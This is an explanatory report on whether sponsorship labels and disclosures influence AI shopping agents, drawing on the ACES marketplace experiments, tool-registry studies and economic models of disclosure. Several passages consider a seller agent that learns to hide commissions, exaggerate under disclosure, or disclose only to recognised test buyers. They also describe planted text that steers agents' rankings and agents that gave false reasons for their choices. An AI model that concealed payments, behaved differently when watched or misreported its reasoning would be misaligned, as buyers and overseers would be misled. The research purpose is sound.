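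Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the instructions as a package, so they can't tell whether the effect came from the chatbot's goal, its method, or the order to hide that goal. The order may have been especially damaging, and an ordinary seller's disclosure wouldn't include one. They also used a single model and chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been persuasive.

Salvi and colleagues also disclosed intent when they warned their labelled group that the chatbot would promote some products, yet this had much less effect, if any. One possible reason is that a general warning gives people little to look for, while the quoted instructions told them which position the chatbot would take and how it would argue. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this. Choosing a free novel isn't much like changing one's mind about a policy, and people may resent a hidden political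 campaign more than a bookseller's recommendation.

When an agent recommends a fryer, the equivalent disclosure would be something like "this agent earns a commission on one model and has instructions to recommend it". The word "sponsored" alone would not disclose the instructions.

### When disclosure makes the advice worse

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled what the persuader did. A human adviser who has to disclose a conflict of interest can respond by changing the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can make advice more biased. Advisers may feel that they have done their moral duty by disclosing the conflict, and so feel freer to exaggerate. They may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. Listeners generally discount biased advice too little, even when they know about the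 conflict.

Suppose a fryer is worth $90 to a buyer, and a reviewer with a hidden commission makes it sound worth $110. A trusting buyer overvalues it by $20. If the reviewer has to disclose the commission, they might exaggerate more and make the fryer sound worth $130. If the buyer takes off $10 because of the commission, they value the fryer at $120. That is $30 too high, so the disclosure has left them worse off. Disclosure would help only if the buyer took off more than the $20 that the reviewer added in response to it.

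Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, tested both reasons for the exaggeration and found that disclosure backfires when listeners don't discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. They also found that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they got unbiased advice at the same time, explicitly contrasted with it.

Researchers disagree about how often disclosure backfires outside the laboratory. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge experiments suggesting that feedback, sanctions and social norms soften the effect. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who told clients about the value of jars of coins. The advisers had an interest in making one jar seem more valuable, but also had reputations to protect. Deck and Tracy concluded that disclosure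 can make the problem worse, but that a duty to disclose may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients.

Cain and Banker are sceptical of the more encouraging results because, they argue, disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Their criticism could also apply to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, because few real advertisers would show their customers an order to conceal a sales goal. The criticism doesn't undermine the comparison with the AI label, but a realistic disclosure of intent might reduce persuasion by less than half.

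An AI seller could exaggerate in response to a disclosure without having any sense of moral duty. A firm could tell its agent to praise a product more strongly whenever a disclosure is present, or an agent that learns from its sales could arrive at the same tactic. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, the assistants promoted sponsored books about as hard with labels as without them. The main change was that they occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. However, the researchers gave the models a fixed instruction to persuade and didn't reward them for sales, so the experiment didn't test either possibility. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their chatbot from knowing which disclosure people had seen, so their study couldn't detect whether disclosure makes a chatbot exaggerate.

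### Attention and content

A label's position, size and colour matter because they affect whether people notice it. A language model that receives the full text of an article gets the label wherever it appears, so there is no reason to expect a label in the middle to work better on a buyer agent than one at the top. Similarly, chatbot users overlooked a small link, but that is no reason to expect a buyer agent to miss it.

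Wording affects people partly through its meaning. Even a careful reader can't tell from the phrase "partner content" whether anyone paid for the article. A language model has to interpret the same phrase, so vague wording could cause problems for agents too, although the threefold difference in human recognition may not apply to them.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result is the most likely to carry over to software, because it depends on what the disclosure says. Almost everyone remembered the AI label, and the two disclosure cards were identical apart from the added instructions. Those instructions gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot's choice of arguments. A buyer agent would have the same reason but might not act on it, because agents may not infer from sponsored tags what a careful reader could.

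The book experiment is harder to classify because its detection score can't distinguish people who ignored the labels from people who read them and decided that sponsorship didn't matter. If people mostly ignored the labels, the weak effect has little bearing on software, but if they read them and trusted the assistant anyway, a buyer agent might do the same.

Cain and colleagues found that listeners discount advice too little even when they know about the adviser's conflict of interest, so inattention doesn't explain the result. This may be a human weakness, or language models may have picked it up from human writing. The researchers' remedy, comparing sources, should be easier for software to use. A buyer agent can check a review site's answer about fryers against an independent laboratory's test of the same fryers in a few seconds, as long as it can find out which of the two sources takes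 commissions.

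## How do AI agents respond to sponsored labels and sales talk?

AI shopping agents choose a product somewhat less often when it has a "Sponsored" tag, and much more often when the marketplace endorses it. The wording of a seller's description also affects their choices, and sometimes leads them to pick a product that can't do the job. Nearly all of this evidence comes from product listings and directories of software tools. No published experiment seems to have compared a seller agent that discloses in conversation that it is paid with one that doesn't.

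### A shop with randomly placed tags

Allouah and colleagues ran the most detailed test of sponsored tags in ACES (Agentic e-Commerce Simulator), their mock marketplace. The October 2025 version of their paper covers three models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each trial, the researchers gave a model a screenshot of a search page with eight products in two rows of four. They told it to act as a personal shopping assistant for someone with no particular requirements, explain its reasoning and put one product in the cart. It had to choose from the screenshot alone, without opening any product pages.

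The products were real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, the researchers generated 500 random versions of the page, shuffling the positions and altering the prices, ratings and review counts. They also put a "Sponsored" tag on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the others, and an "Only X Remaining" tag on another. Because the researchers assigned the tags at random, the tagged products were on average no better or worse than the rest, so if an agent chose them less often, the tag was the cause.

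To separate the tag's effect from everything else on the page, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, a standard statistical model of choices among several options. It gives each product *j* a score:

V(j) = position + tags + b₁ × ln(price) + b₂ × rating + b₃ × ln(number of reviews) + a constant for that product

The probability that the agent chooses product *j* is its share of the exponentiated scores:

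P(j) = exp(V(j)) / [exp(V(1)) + exp(V(2)) + … + exp(V(8))]

A tag adds a fixed coefficient, β, to a product's score, which multiplies the product's odds of selection by exp(β) if nothing else on the page changes. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the sponsored tag's coefficient was −0.263, so the tag multiplies the odds by exp(−0.263), or about 0.77. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the odds fall from 0.111 to 0.085, which lowers the probability to 7.9%. The drop in percentage points depends on the starting probability, and a product with a 50% chance would fall to about 43%.

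The table shows how likely a product is to be selected with each tag if it would have a 10% chance without the tag. The last two columns are from a second version of the experiment, which used a list of data instead of a web page.

| Model | "Sponsored", web page | "Overall Pick", web page | "Sponsored", data list | "Overall Pick", data list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% | 5.4% | 58.4% |
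| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% | 8.9% | 72.7% |

On the web page, the sponsored tag had a small effect that was estimated imprecisely. Claude's coefficient is −0.135 with a standard error of 0.068, so a product otherwise chosen 10% of the time could be chosen anywhere from about 7.8% to almost exactly 10% of the time with the tag. The ranges for the other two models overlap with Claude's, and the data don't show that any of the three discounts advertising more than the others. The endorsement's effect was several times larger for every model, even though the researchers assigned the badge at random.

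A merchant who buys a placement gets a better position as well as a sponsored tag, and for two of the models the position raised a product's chance of being chosen far more than the tag lowered it. Suppose a product with a 10% chance of being chosen moves from the bottom row to the top row of the same column and gets a sponsored tag. By the coefficients in the paper, its chance would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1, but only to 11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was less affected by row. Advertising could therefore raise sales overall even if the tag itself made an agent less likely to choose the product.

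Allouah and colleagues interpret the negative effect of the "Sponsored" tag as a sign that agents discount advertising. The effect of the scarcity tag gives some reason to doubt this. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the web page, "Only X Remaining" reduced a 10% chance to about 7.3%, a slightly larger drop than "Sponsored" caused. With Claude Sonnet 4 in the data list, the coefficients for the two tags were −0.674 and −0.673. Low stock doesn't imply that anyone paid for the listing, so the agents may have been avoiding anything that looked like marketing, without working out what a payment implies about a product's place on the page.

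### The same tags in a data field

In the second version of the experiment, which imitated a direct data connection, the agent received eight product records as text, without images. A later poster by Allouah and colleagues shows the format, in which a field called "sponsored" is set to "true" for a sponsored toothpaste and "false" for an unsponsored one. This field is a machine-readable disclosure, so the last two columns of the table report a direct test of such disclosure, at least on listings.

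When the agents received the listings as data instead of screenshots, they still penalised sponsored products. GPT-4.1's penalty grew much larger, with a sponsored tag cutting its chance of choosing a product from 10% to 1.8%. It may have missed some of the small tags in the screenshots, whereas a data field is hard to miss. But the instructions also changed, from asking the agent to explain its reasoning before choosing to asking it to choose first and then briefly give a reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash's penalty barely changed, but that result is based on a fifth as many trials as the others.

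The size of the penalty also depended on what the agent knew about its user. The researchers added the sentence "The user is price sensitive" to the instructions. (They also told the agent to ignore position, but that instruction alone had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1.) On the web page, the "Overall Pick" effect vanished for those two models and shrank by almost nine-tenths for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sponsored tag's coefficient stayed between −0.26 and −0.28, but price mattered so much more that a price cut of 3% to 5% would have offset the tag, compared with 8% to 14% under the original instructions. In the data list, GPT-4.1's coefficient for the tag itself shrank from −1.815 to −0.556.

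An agent given clear requirements therefore seems to rely less on badges of any kind. Real shoppers usually have requirements, and even the request in the air fryer example, "an air fryer under $120", gives an agent more to go on than the agents in the main experiment had.

### Later models

All three models have successors, and an update can change which products a buyer agent chooses. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent went from slightly favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. One fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, although nothing about the watch or its competitors had changed.

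The poster features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. It reports that sponsored tags still make a product less likely to be selected and that promotion by the platform still makes it more likely, but it doesn't give effect sizes.

In *Advertising to Agents: Measuring Description-Framing Bias in LLM Tool Selection*, Haochuan Wang (2026) studied the registries where agents find software tools, such as a weather service or an email sender. Each provider writes its own tool's listing and gets business when an agent picks the tool. In one experiment, an agent chose between two listings for the same tool, one neutral and one full of sales language. For some models from 2026, Wang then added a "Sponsored" label, or instead put a general warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners.

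| Model | Chose the sales-heavy listing, no disclosure | Change with a "Sponsored" label | Change with a general warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | −3 points | +1 |
| o4-mini | 92% | −34 points | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82% | −26 points | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 81% | −27 points | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68% | −29 points | −12 |

The changes come from three consumer categories, so subtracting them from the first column gives only a rough estimate of the remaining share. Wang concludes that the sales-heavy listing stayed ahead for most models despite the label.

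A drop of 26 to 34 points looks much bigger than anything in the ACES web page experiment partly because the listings started from such a high share. If GPT-4.1's coefficient from the web page applied to a product with an 80% chance of selection, the tag would lower that chance by about 4 points. With the coefficient from the data list, the drop would be about 41 points. The drops for four of Wang's five models fall between those figures.

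Wang ran this experiment without fixing the hypotheses in advance, and chose categories where earlier runs had shown large effects. The sales-heavy descriptions were also longer than the neutral ones and hinted at extra capabilities. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. Still, this seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing disclosed against undisclosed promotion on an AI audience, because the label appeared beside text written to persuade.

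Agents given the general warning knew that some listings were commercial, but not which ones. The listing full of sales language was the obvious suspect, yet only Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it noticeably less often. People responded similarly in the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, where a warning and labels together did little to reduce persuasion.

An agent's reaction may also depend on whom it works for. Wang cites a second 2026 paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma, in which agents treated sponsored listings differently depending on whom their instructions said they served. If so, a result from an independent shopping assistant may not hold for a marketplace's own assistant, even if both run on the same model.

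### Rewritten descriptions and empty praise

Allouah and colleagues also measured how much a seller could gain by improving a listing's wording. They first ran 200 trials in each product category to find each product's market share, then picked one product at random. A seller agent running on GPT-4.1 got a screenshot of the page, the sales figures and the product's true features, and suggested a better title. Its instructions prohibited invented features and irrelevant keywords. The researchers then repeated the 200 trials with only the title changed.

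On average, the product gained 2.7 percentage points of market share with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but three-quarters of the seller agent's rewrites made no significant difference. One that did was for a desk mat whose title had begun "Leather Desk Pad Protector". The seller agent added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" towards the front, and GPT-4.1 chose the mat 21.8 percentage points more often. The mat gained 5.3 points with Claude, and the new title made no significant difference with Gemini.

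The new title added "large", which a buyer could check against the dimensions in the title, but otherwise only rearranged facts from the old one. It arguably described the mat better, and a regulator would have little reason to object to it. But a seller who can gain 5 points by rewriting a title can influence agents more cheaply than by buying a placement tagged as sponsored.

Wang tested language that contains no information. In a preregistered study, with hypotheses and analysis fixed beforehand, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini chose between two tools with equivalent functions. Some descriptions included praise, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool" or a claim that well-known software architects vouched for the tool. Combining four kinds of praise raised a tool's share of the choices by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. A single superlative worked about as well as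 a checkable specification, such as the forecast's resolution.

Praise sometimes led the agents to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. When a tool's capacity was too small for the task, such as emailing 120 recipients, praise raised the rate at which nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and mini from 0% to 21%. Neither model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much it was praised. The worst errors came when an agent had to convert units. For a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it.

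An agent making the equivalent mistake with air fryers would reject a model with the wrong voltage but accept one with a 2.5-litre "family-size" basket when the person had asked for one that holds a whole chicken. A sponsorship disclosure wouldn't help much with that. When the registry showed limits as structured data and removed the sales text, nano chose the capable tool 88% of the time, up from 49%.

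Both models were small and cheap, and Wang's results are provisional until independent raters confirm that the praise contains no factual claims. Still, the combined praise raised a tool's share by 35 and 31 points in categories Wang had set aside for a final test. Wang also cites experiments by Faghih and colleagues in which edits to a tool's description, including assertive claims and usage examples, made GPT-4.1 use it more than ten times as often. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding biasing phrases to inferior options could mislead even highly capable models in online shopping, academic and recruitment decisions.

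### Promotions designed for people

Agents respond much less predictably to the usual sales techniques of online shops. Sabbah and Acar (2026), in *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, tested eight of these techniques on four models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the agents the way they influence people. Scarcity cues and strike-through prices, which show a higher "old" price crossed out, had inconsistent or negative effects. According to the Global Retail Alliance, the models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agile Brand Guide reports that the study simulated more than 16,000 purchases, and that countdown timers and bundles had no stable effect either.

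This is consistent with ACES, where adding 0.1 to a product's rating raised its chance of selection from 10% to between 15% and 20%, while the scarcity tag either had no effect on that chance or reduced it. It is harder to reconcile with the strong effect of praise in Wang's registries. One difference is that a countdown timer works by making people impatient, and a language model has no reason to be impatient. A phrase like "world-class" is part of the description the model has to evaluate, and often little else distinguishes two tools. Models differ here as well, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not respond to any of the individual kinds of praise.

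In a 2025 experiment, web-browsing agents chose hotels on a site that contained advertisements. Search Engine Journal reports that the agents running on GPT-4o and Claude responded more to advertisements with relevant keywords, while Gemini relied heavily on the site's filters. It also reports that Claude put more of the promotional language into its own output. This is a concern because a person who reads advertising copy in their own agent's output has no reason to suspect that a hotel wrote it, even if the original advertisement had a label.

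More careful reasoning may make agents less susceptible to some of these influences. Agile Brand Guide describes the reasoning models in Sabbah and Acar's study as more sceptical, in several cases apparently treating overt persuasion as a bad sign. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models over 7,000 simulated shopping sessions and found that a listing's position affected the final choice mainly when the agent used little reasoning effort. But *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) found that more reasoning effort generally made little difference in tests of text planted to steer agents' rankings.

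### What the tag experiments can't tell a regulator

Nobody paid for sponsorship in ACES. A product counted as sponsored only because it had a tag, so agents had no hidden sponsorship to find. The results show how agents react to the word "Sponsored", but not whether they would have suspected an unlabelled advertisement. Wang's test of a general warning suggests that most of those models wouldn't have, but it measured only whether suspicion changed their choices. An agent could have recognised the sales-heavy listing as advertising and preferred it anyway.

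It's also unclear whether the agent's bias against sponsored products helped the buyer. By the ACES coefficients, GPT-4.1 was equally likely to choose a sponsored product at $110 and an identical untagged one at about $128 on the web page. In the data list, the untagged product could cost about $236 and still be equally likely to be chosen. A person using such an agent could pay more than double for the same fryer to avoid a label. Since the researchers assigned tags at random, sponsored products were no worse than the others, and the best response was to ignore the tag.

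Real sponsored tags may carry some information about the product. Merchants may advertise the fryers that nobody would otherwise buy, in which case it is sensible for an agent to rank sponsored fryers lower, or the makers of good fryers may be able to afford more advertising. An agent can't tell which from the tag, and the right adjustment would differ from one marketplace to another. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes more broadly that none of these experiments shows that a model's choice of product benefits the individual buyer.

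AI agents may overreact to disclosures. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* adapted a task from research on human decisions and found that language models responded far more than people did to cues such as suggestions, defaults and highlighted information. A disclosure is also a cue, and GPT-4.1's response to a single data field looks like an example of overreaction.

A label must also reach the agent. The Pricer tested ten AI agents and found that nine missed a sponsored paragraph that a script added after the page loaded, because they had fetched only the page's original code. Half of the ten also missed an ordinary written product recommendation. Missing a label does no harm if the agent misses the advertisement too. It is more worrying when a page includes a recommendation in its original code but loads the affiliate notice by script, because an agent can then read the recommendation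 without the notice.

A disclosure could be more or less effective in a conversation than on a listing. On a listing, the marketplace labels the placement as an advertisement. In a conversation, the seller agent discloses its own commission, and the buyer agent might trust it more for being frank. The seller agent can also go on to say that the commission never affects its reviews. But the buyer agent can ask how much the commission is and whether the seller agent earns the same on other fryers, which it can't do with a tag on a product page.

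Agents can already trade with each other in conversation, so such an experiment is practical. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents acting for human volunteers made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic secretly varied which model represented each person, and people with Claude Opus 4.5 got objectively better outcomes than people with the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Those with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The project didn't test sponsorship, but its results suggest that people's reported satisfaction would be a poor measure of whether hidden commissions had hurt them.

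### An experiment on disclosure in conversation

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) provides a useful model for the missing experiment. It has an AI agent bargain on a person's behalf with a counterparty that follows a fixed script. It runs each negotiation twice, once unchanged and once with one added sentence that discloses private information. When both runs ended in a deal and the agent hadn't already disclosed anything, the sentence reduced the normalised gain from the deal by 0.30 to 0.32. Because the script never varied, the sentence was the only planned difference between the runs.

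For advertising, the scripted party would be the review site's agent. A buyer agent asks it for the best air fryer under $120, and the script always recommends the same $110 model in the same words. The researchers would vary only what follows:

- nothing
- an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as how long the site has been testing fryers
- "Nobody pays us for our recommendations"
- "We earn a commission if you buy this fryer"
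- the same commission, stated only in a data field
- nothing again, but with the brand's own agent as the speaker

Comparing the commission sentence with the irrelevant one would separate the effect of mentioning a payment from the effect of adding any sentence. If denying a commission made no difference, the buyer agent had probably been assuming that a review site that didn't mention one was independent. If the brand's agent was as persuasive as the review site that said nothing about commissions, the buyer agent probably wasn't discounting claims even when the source had an obvious interest in the sale.

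Some buyer agents would ask about payment without prompting, so the script would need an answer. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the agents had already disclosed the information on their own in up to 42% of the natural runs, which made the sentence's average effect look smaller. An advertising experiment should therefore report separately on the conversations in which the buyer agent asked. It should also let the agent look up the site's affiliate policy, and record whether it does, since a careful agent would discover an unmentioned payment that way.

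To find out whether a disclosure helps the buyer, the researchers have to know which fryer is best. They could use the earlier example of five fryers, each with a 20% chance of being the best. An honest reviewer's recommendation should raise a fryer's chance to 50%, while a recommendation from a reviewer who picks whichever fryer it is paid to promote should leave it at 20%. The researchers would tell the buyer agent how each kind of reviewer behaves, then ask for its estimate. If the agent can't tell which kind it is dealing with, its estimate should fall between 20% and 50%. An agent that still answered 50% after hearing about the payment would be too trusting, and one that answered 5% would be too suspicious.

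An experimenter could check this by raising the price of the recommended fryer from one trial to the next until the agent switches, and seeing how far a disclosure lowers the price at which it does. The choice of fryer alone isn't enough, because an agent that gives the recommended fryer anything above a 20% chance of being the best should still buy it, since each of the other four then has less than a 20% chance. The agent's explanation isn't enough either. In ACES, agents sometimes identified the cheapest of several otherwise identical products and then bought another one, either giving no justification or claiming that the low price must be a display error.

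Some trials could also give the agent a requirement that leaves no room for judgement. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deceptive behaviour, includes a task in which the user wants every cart item rated below 4.2 moved to a wish list, and the cart contains a sponsored umbrella rated 4.0. Anyone can then check whether the agent moved the umbrella and reported its actions honestly. An equivalent fryer task would show whether a buyer agent includes the seller's disclosure in its summary to its principal.

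Smaller effects take more conversations to detect. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of agents that buy the recommended fryer, a test would need about 385 conversations for each version of the script. Detecting a fall from 10% to 7.9%, the effect ACES found on the web page, would take about 2,900 per version. Both are feasible with software buyers, although the whole set would have to be repeated for each model and after major updates.

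A fixed script has a serious weakness because it can't adapt as a real seller agent could. After the scripted trials, the researchers could replace it with a live agent that earns a reward for each sale and has to disclose its commission in half of the conversations. If the agent learned to exaggerate more when it had to disclose, as human advisers did in the experiments by Cain and colleagues, the buyer agents could end up with worse fryers than they would without disclosure, even if they discounted every disclosed recommendation.

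## Would sellers label honestly if labels cost them sales?

Sellers probably wouldn't label honestly unless they feared a penalty or buyer agents distrusted sellers who didn't disclose, because a merchant with a paid placement sells more to AI agents without a "Sponsored" tag than with one. In the early 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which distrust alone would make sellers disclose, but agent markets don't seem to meet them. Most buyer agents show little suspicion of unlabelled promotion, and a reviewer who takes no money can't easily prove it.

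### What a merchant gains by hiding the label

The coefficients that Allouah and colleagues estimated also show how much a merchant would gain by hiding the tag on a paid placement. Suppose GPT-4.1, acting as the buyer, chooses an air fryer in the bottom row 10% of the time, which is odds of 0.111. If the maker pays to move it to the top row of the same column, the odds rise by a factor of exp(1.045), or 2.84, to 0.316, which is a 24.0% chance. The tag then multiplies the odds by exp(−0.248), or 0.78, which lowers the chance to 19.8%.

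| Model | Before paying | Top row, labelled | Top row, unlabelled | Gain from hiding the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 24.8% | 27.4% | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 19.8% | 24.0% | 4.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 10.8% | 13.5% | 2.8 points |

(The gains are calculated from unrounded figures.) With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the label removes nearly four-fifths of the benefit, so a placement that was worth its price without a label might not be with one.

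These are rough estimates. With Gemini, hiding the tag could gain a seller anywhere from 1.5 to 4.0 points, given the standard error on the tag coefficient. When Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment in late September 2025, GPT-4.1's coefficients implied a gain of 5.9 points, up from 4.2.

The incentive changes when the agent reads a data list instead of a web page. GPT-4.1's tag coefficient there is −1.815, which outweighs the +1.078 for moving from last place to first. A fryer that GPT-4.1 chose 10% of the time in last place would rise to 24.6% in first place without a tag, but fall to 5.0% with one. An honest merchant would do better not to advertise. If buyer agents react this strongly to labels, the only merchants still paying for placement may be those who hide that they paid.

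Sometimes a seller gains nothing from a prominent placement, labeled or not. When the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Flash that its user was price sensitive, being in the top row of the web page became a slight disadvantage.

All these figures assume that the other seven listings stay the same. If all eight had the tag, it would change every score by the same amount, so no merchant would lose sales to a rival because of it. The experiment never tagged more than four listings, however. Merchants might accept a labelling rule that applied to everyone, although each would still profit from being the only one to break it.

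### How large the penalty has to be

Let *g* be the profit from hiding a label, *d* the chance that the seller is caught and punished, and *F* the cost of the punishment, including lost business. A seller who cares only about money will label honestly if

d × F > g

Suppose agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash see the fryer in 100,000 shopping sessions, and the merchant makes $10 on each sale. A gain of 2.8 points is 2,800 extra sales, or $28,000. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the penalty must exceed $28,000 / 0.05, or about $560,000, to outweigh that gain. With GPT-4.1, the gain would be about $42,000 and the penalty would have to exceed $840,000.

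Making the merchant hand back the profit would therefore deter almost nobody. A 5% chance of losing $28,000 costs $1,400 on average.

Penalties under existing law may not reach $560,000 either. A firm's first violation of Section 5 usually brings no fine, so *F* consists of legal fees and bad publicity. If the firm then breaches the FTC's order, twelve violations at just over $50,000 each would exceed $560,000, so the total depends largely on whether a regulator counts each message as a violation or the whole campaign as one. In the UK, a fine of 10% of worldwide turnover would reach $560,000 only if the firm's turnover was at least $5.6 million.

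A marketplace can impose a large penalty more easily, by expelling the merchant. If the merchant earned $600,000 a year there, a one-year ban would be enough to deter it even at a 5% chance of detection.

If a firm trains a seller agent only to increase sales, the agent may learn to leave out disclosures no matter how large the fine is, because the fine is not part of its training. A penalty works on such an agent only if it gives the firm a reason to check what the agent writes.

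### How anyone would find out

There seems to be no published estimate of how often hidden payments to AI agents are detected, so the 5% is only an illustration. It could come from a 20% chance that an investigator looks at the seller, a 50% chance that the investigator then finds proof, and a 50% chance that a penalty follows.

Investigators can make test purchases cheaply when the shopper is software. If a review site's agent hides its commission in only one conversation in 20, an investigator who runs 59 test conversations has a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. But the investigator can't prove from a transcript alone that someone paid the agent to praise a fryer. In the Lord & Taylor case, the FTC had contracts to prove payment.

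A regulator could check for undisclosed commissions by paying one itself. It would list a decoy fryer, offer the review site a commission on it, and send test buyers to see whether the site's agent mentions the commission. This would catch only sites that accept new advertisers. A seller agent that could recognise test buyers might also disclose the commission only to them.

Logs show what the agents said, but the records of who paid are in the accounts of merchants and affiliate networks. Commissions are easier to trace than flat fees because a shop must know which site sent each buyer in order to pay that site. It usually learns this from a code in the link, which a buyer agent could also notice. A flat fee for featuring a fryer may leave no trace in the conversation, so an auditor would need access to the site's accounts.

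Allouah and colleagues propose another kind of audit, in which public dashboards show how each shopping agent responds to positions, tags and prices. A regulator could use these to estimate *g* for current models and set penalties accordingly, though they wouldn't expose a dishonest seller.

Rivals may be the most motivated to investigate, because the 2,800 extra sales would otherwise have gone to the other seven merchants. Those merchants can run their own test purchases.

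### When silence gives a seller away

Enforcement would matter less if buyers assumed the worst about anything a seller left out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may stay silent or be vague, but can't lie, because anyone can open the box later and count.

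If the box contained three apples, the seller could truthfully say "at least three" and get a better price than by saying nothing. Buyers therefore take silence to mean that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Being vague never gets the seller a better price, so the seller reveals the number. Grossman ruled out lying to isolate what a disclosure law would add to a law against false statements, and it adds nothing when buyers reason this way.

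Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Both wrote about product quality, but the argument could apply to commissions too. Suppose review sites earn commissions of between 0% and 10% and can prove their rate. Sites that earn nothing would prove it. Among the rest, those with the lowest rates would then want to prove theirs, and so on up the scale, until a buyer agent could assume that any site that doesn't disclose its rate earns 10%. A site would then lose no more sales by labeling than by staying silent.

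This argument has trouble with agent markets for several reasons:

- **Proof.** A contract proves that a payment exists. It is much harder for a site to prove that nobody pays it, since there could always be another contract.
- **Knowing that something is missing.** The apple buyer knows that there is a number to disclose. A buyer agent doesn't know whether a particular review site has a commission to hide. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and left the case of an unknown number of facts for others to explore.
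- **Suspicion.** Buyers have to assume the worst, but a general warning hardly changed the choices of most models in Wang's tool registries.

In the earlier example with five fryers, a buyer agent that can't tell honest reviewers from paid ones gives the recommended fryer about a 27% chance of being the best. If a paid reviewer disclosed the payment, the agent would lower that estimate to 20%, which is all the recommendation justifies, so the reviewer doesn't disclose it.

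Honest reviewers would prove that they take no money if they could, because this would raise their credibility from 27% to 50%. Only paid reviewers would then stay silent, so a rational buyer agent would give their recommendations 20% credibility, and they would lose nothing by disclosing. A reliable way to certify independence might therefore achieve more than a label for paid reviewers, provided that buyer agents inferred from a missing certificate that the reviewer was paid.

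Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. In that case the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer can't hold any particular omission against him. A person reading a phone screen is in much the same position. An agent can read far more, but it has the same problem when it receives data in a fixed set of fields with none for payment. If a payment field were required, the agent could see when a seller had left it blank.

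### What an unverifiable claim is worth

Much of what a review site's agent tells a buyer agent can't be checked before the purchase. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who can say anything without penalty to a receiver who knows the sender's motives. They found that the sender reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that the receiver learns more when their interests are closer.

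In the best-known example from their paper, applied here to fryers, a fryer is worth between $0 and $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. The buyer will pay whatever it thinks the fryer is worth, and the reviewer would like it to pay a fixed amount more than that. If *b* is this amount as a share of the range, the reviewer can credibly use at most *N* different messages, where *N* is the largest whole number for which

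2N(N − 1)b < 1

If the reviewer wants the buyer to overpay by $10, *b* is 0.1 and *N* is 2, so the reviewer can convey only "worth less than $30" or "worth more than $30". If the item is worth exactly $30, the reviewer wants the buyer to pay $40. The two messages would lead the buyer to pay $15 or $65, which are equally far from $40, so the reviewer has no reason to cheat at the boundary. With a $5 bias, the reviewer has three credible messages, but with a bias of $25 or more there is only one, so the buyer learns nothing.

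A site that earns money from only one maker may want that maker's fryer sold whatever its quality. If one description sold more fryers than another, the site would always use it, so the description would carry no information about quality. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the parties want the same thing, and talk is useless when their interests are directly opposed. Most review sites are between these extremes, since they also need readers to come back.

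This model's weak point for agent markets is its assumption that the receiver knows the sender's bias. A buyer agent that isn't told about a commission may mistake a rough or inflated claim for a precise one. Disclosing the sponsorship would let it judge how much precision to expect.

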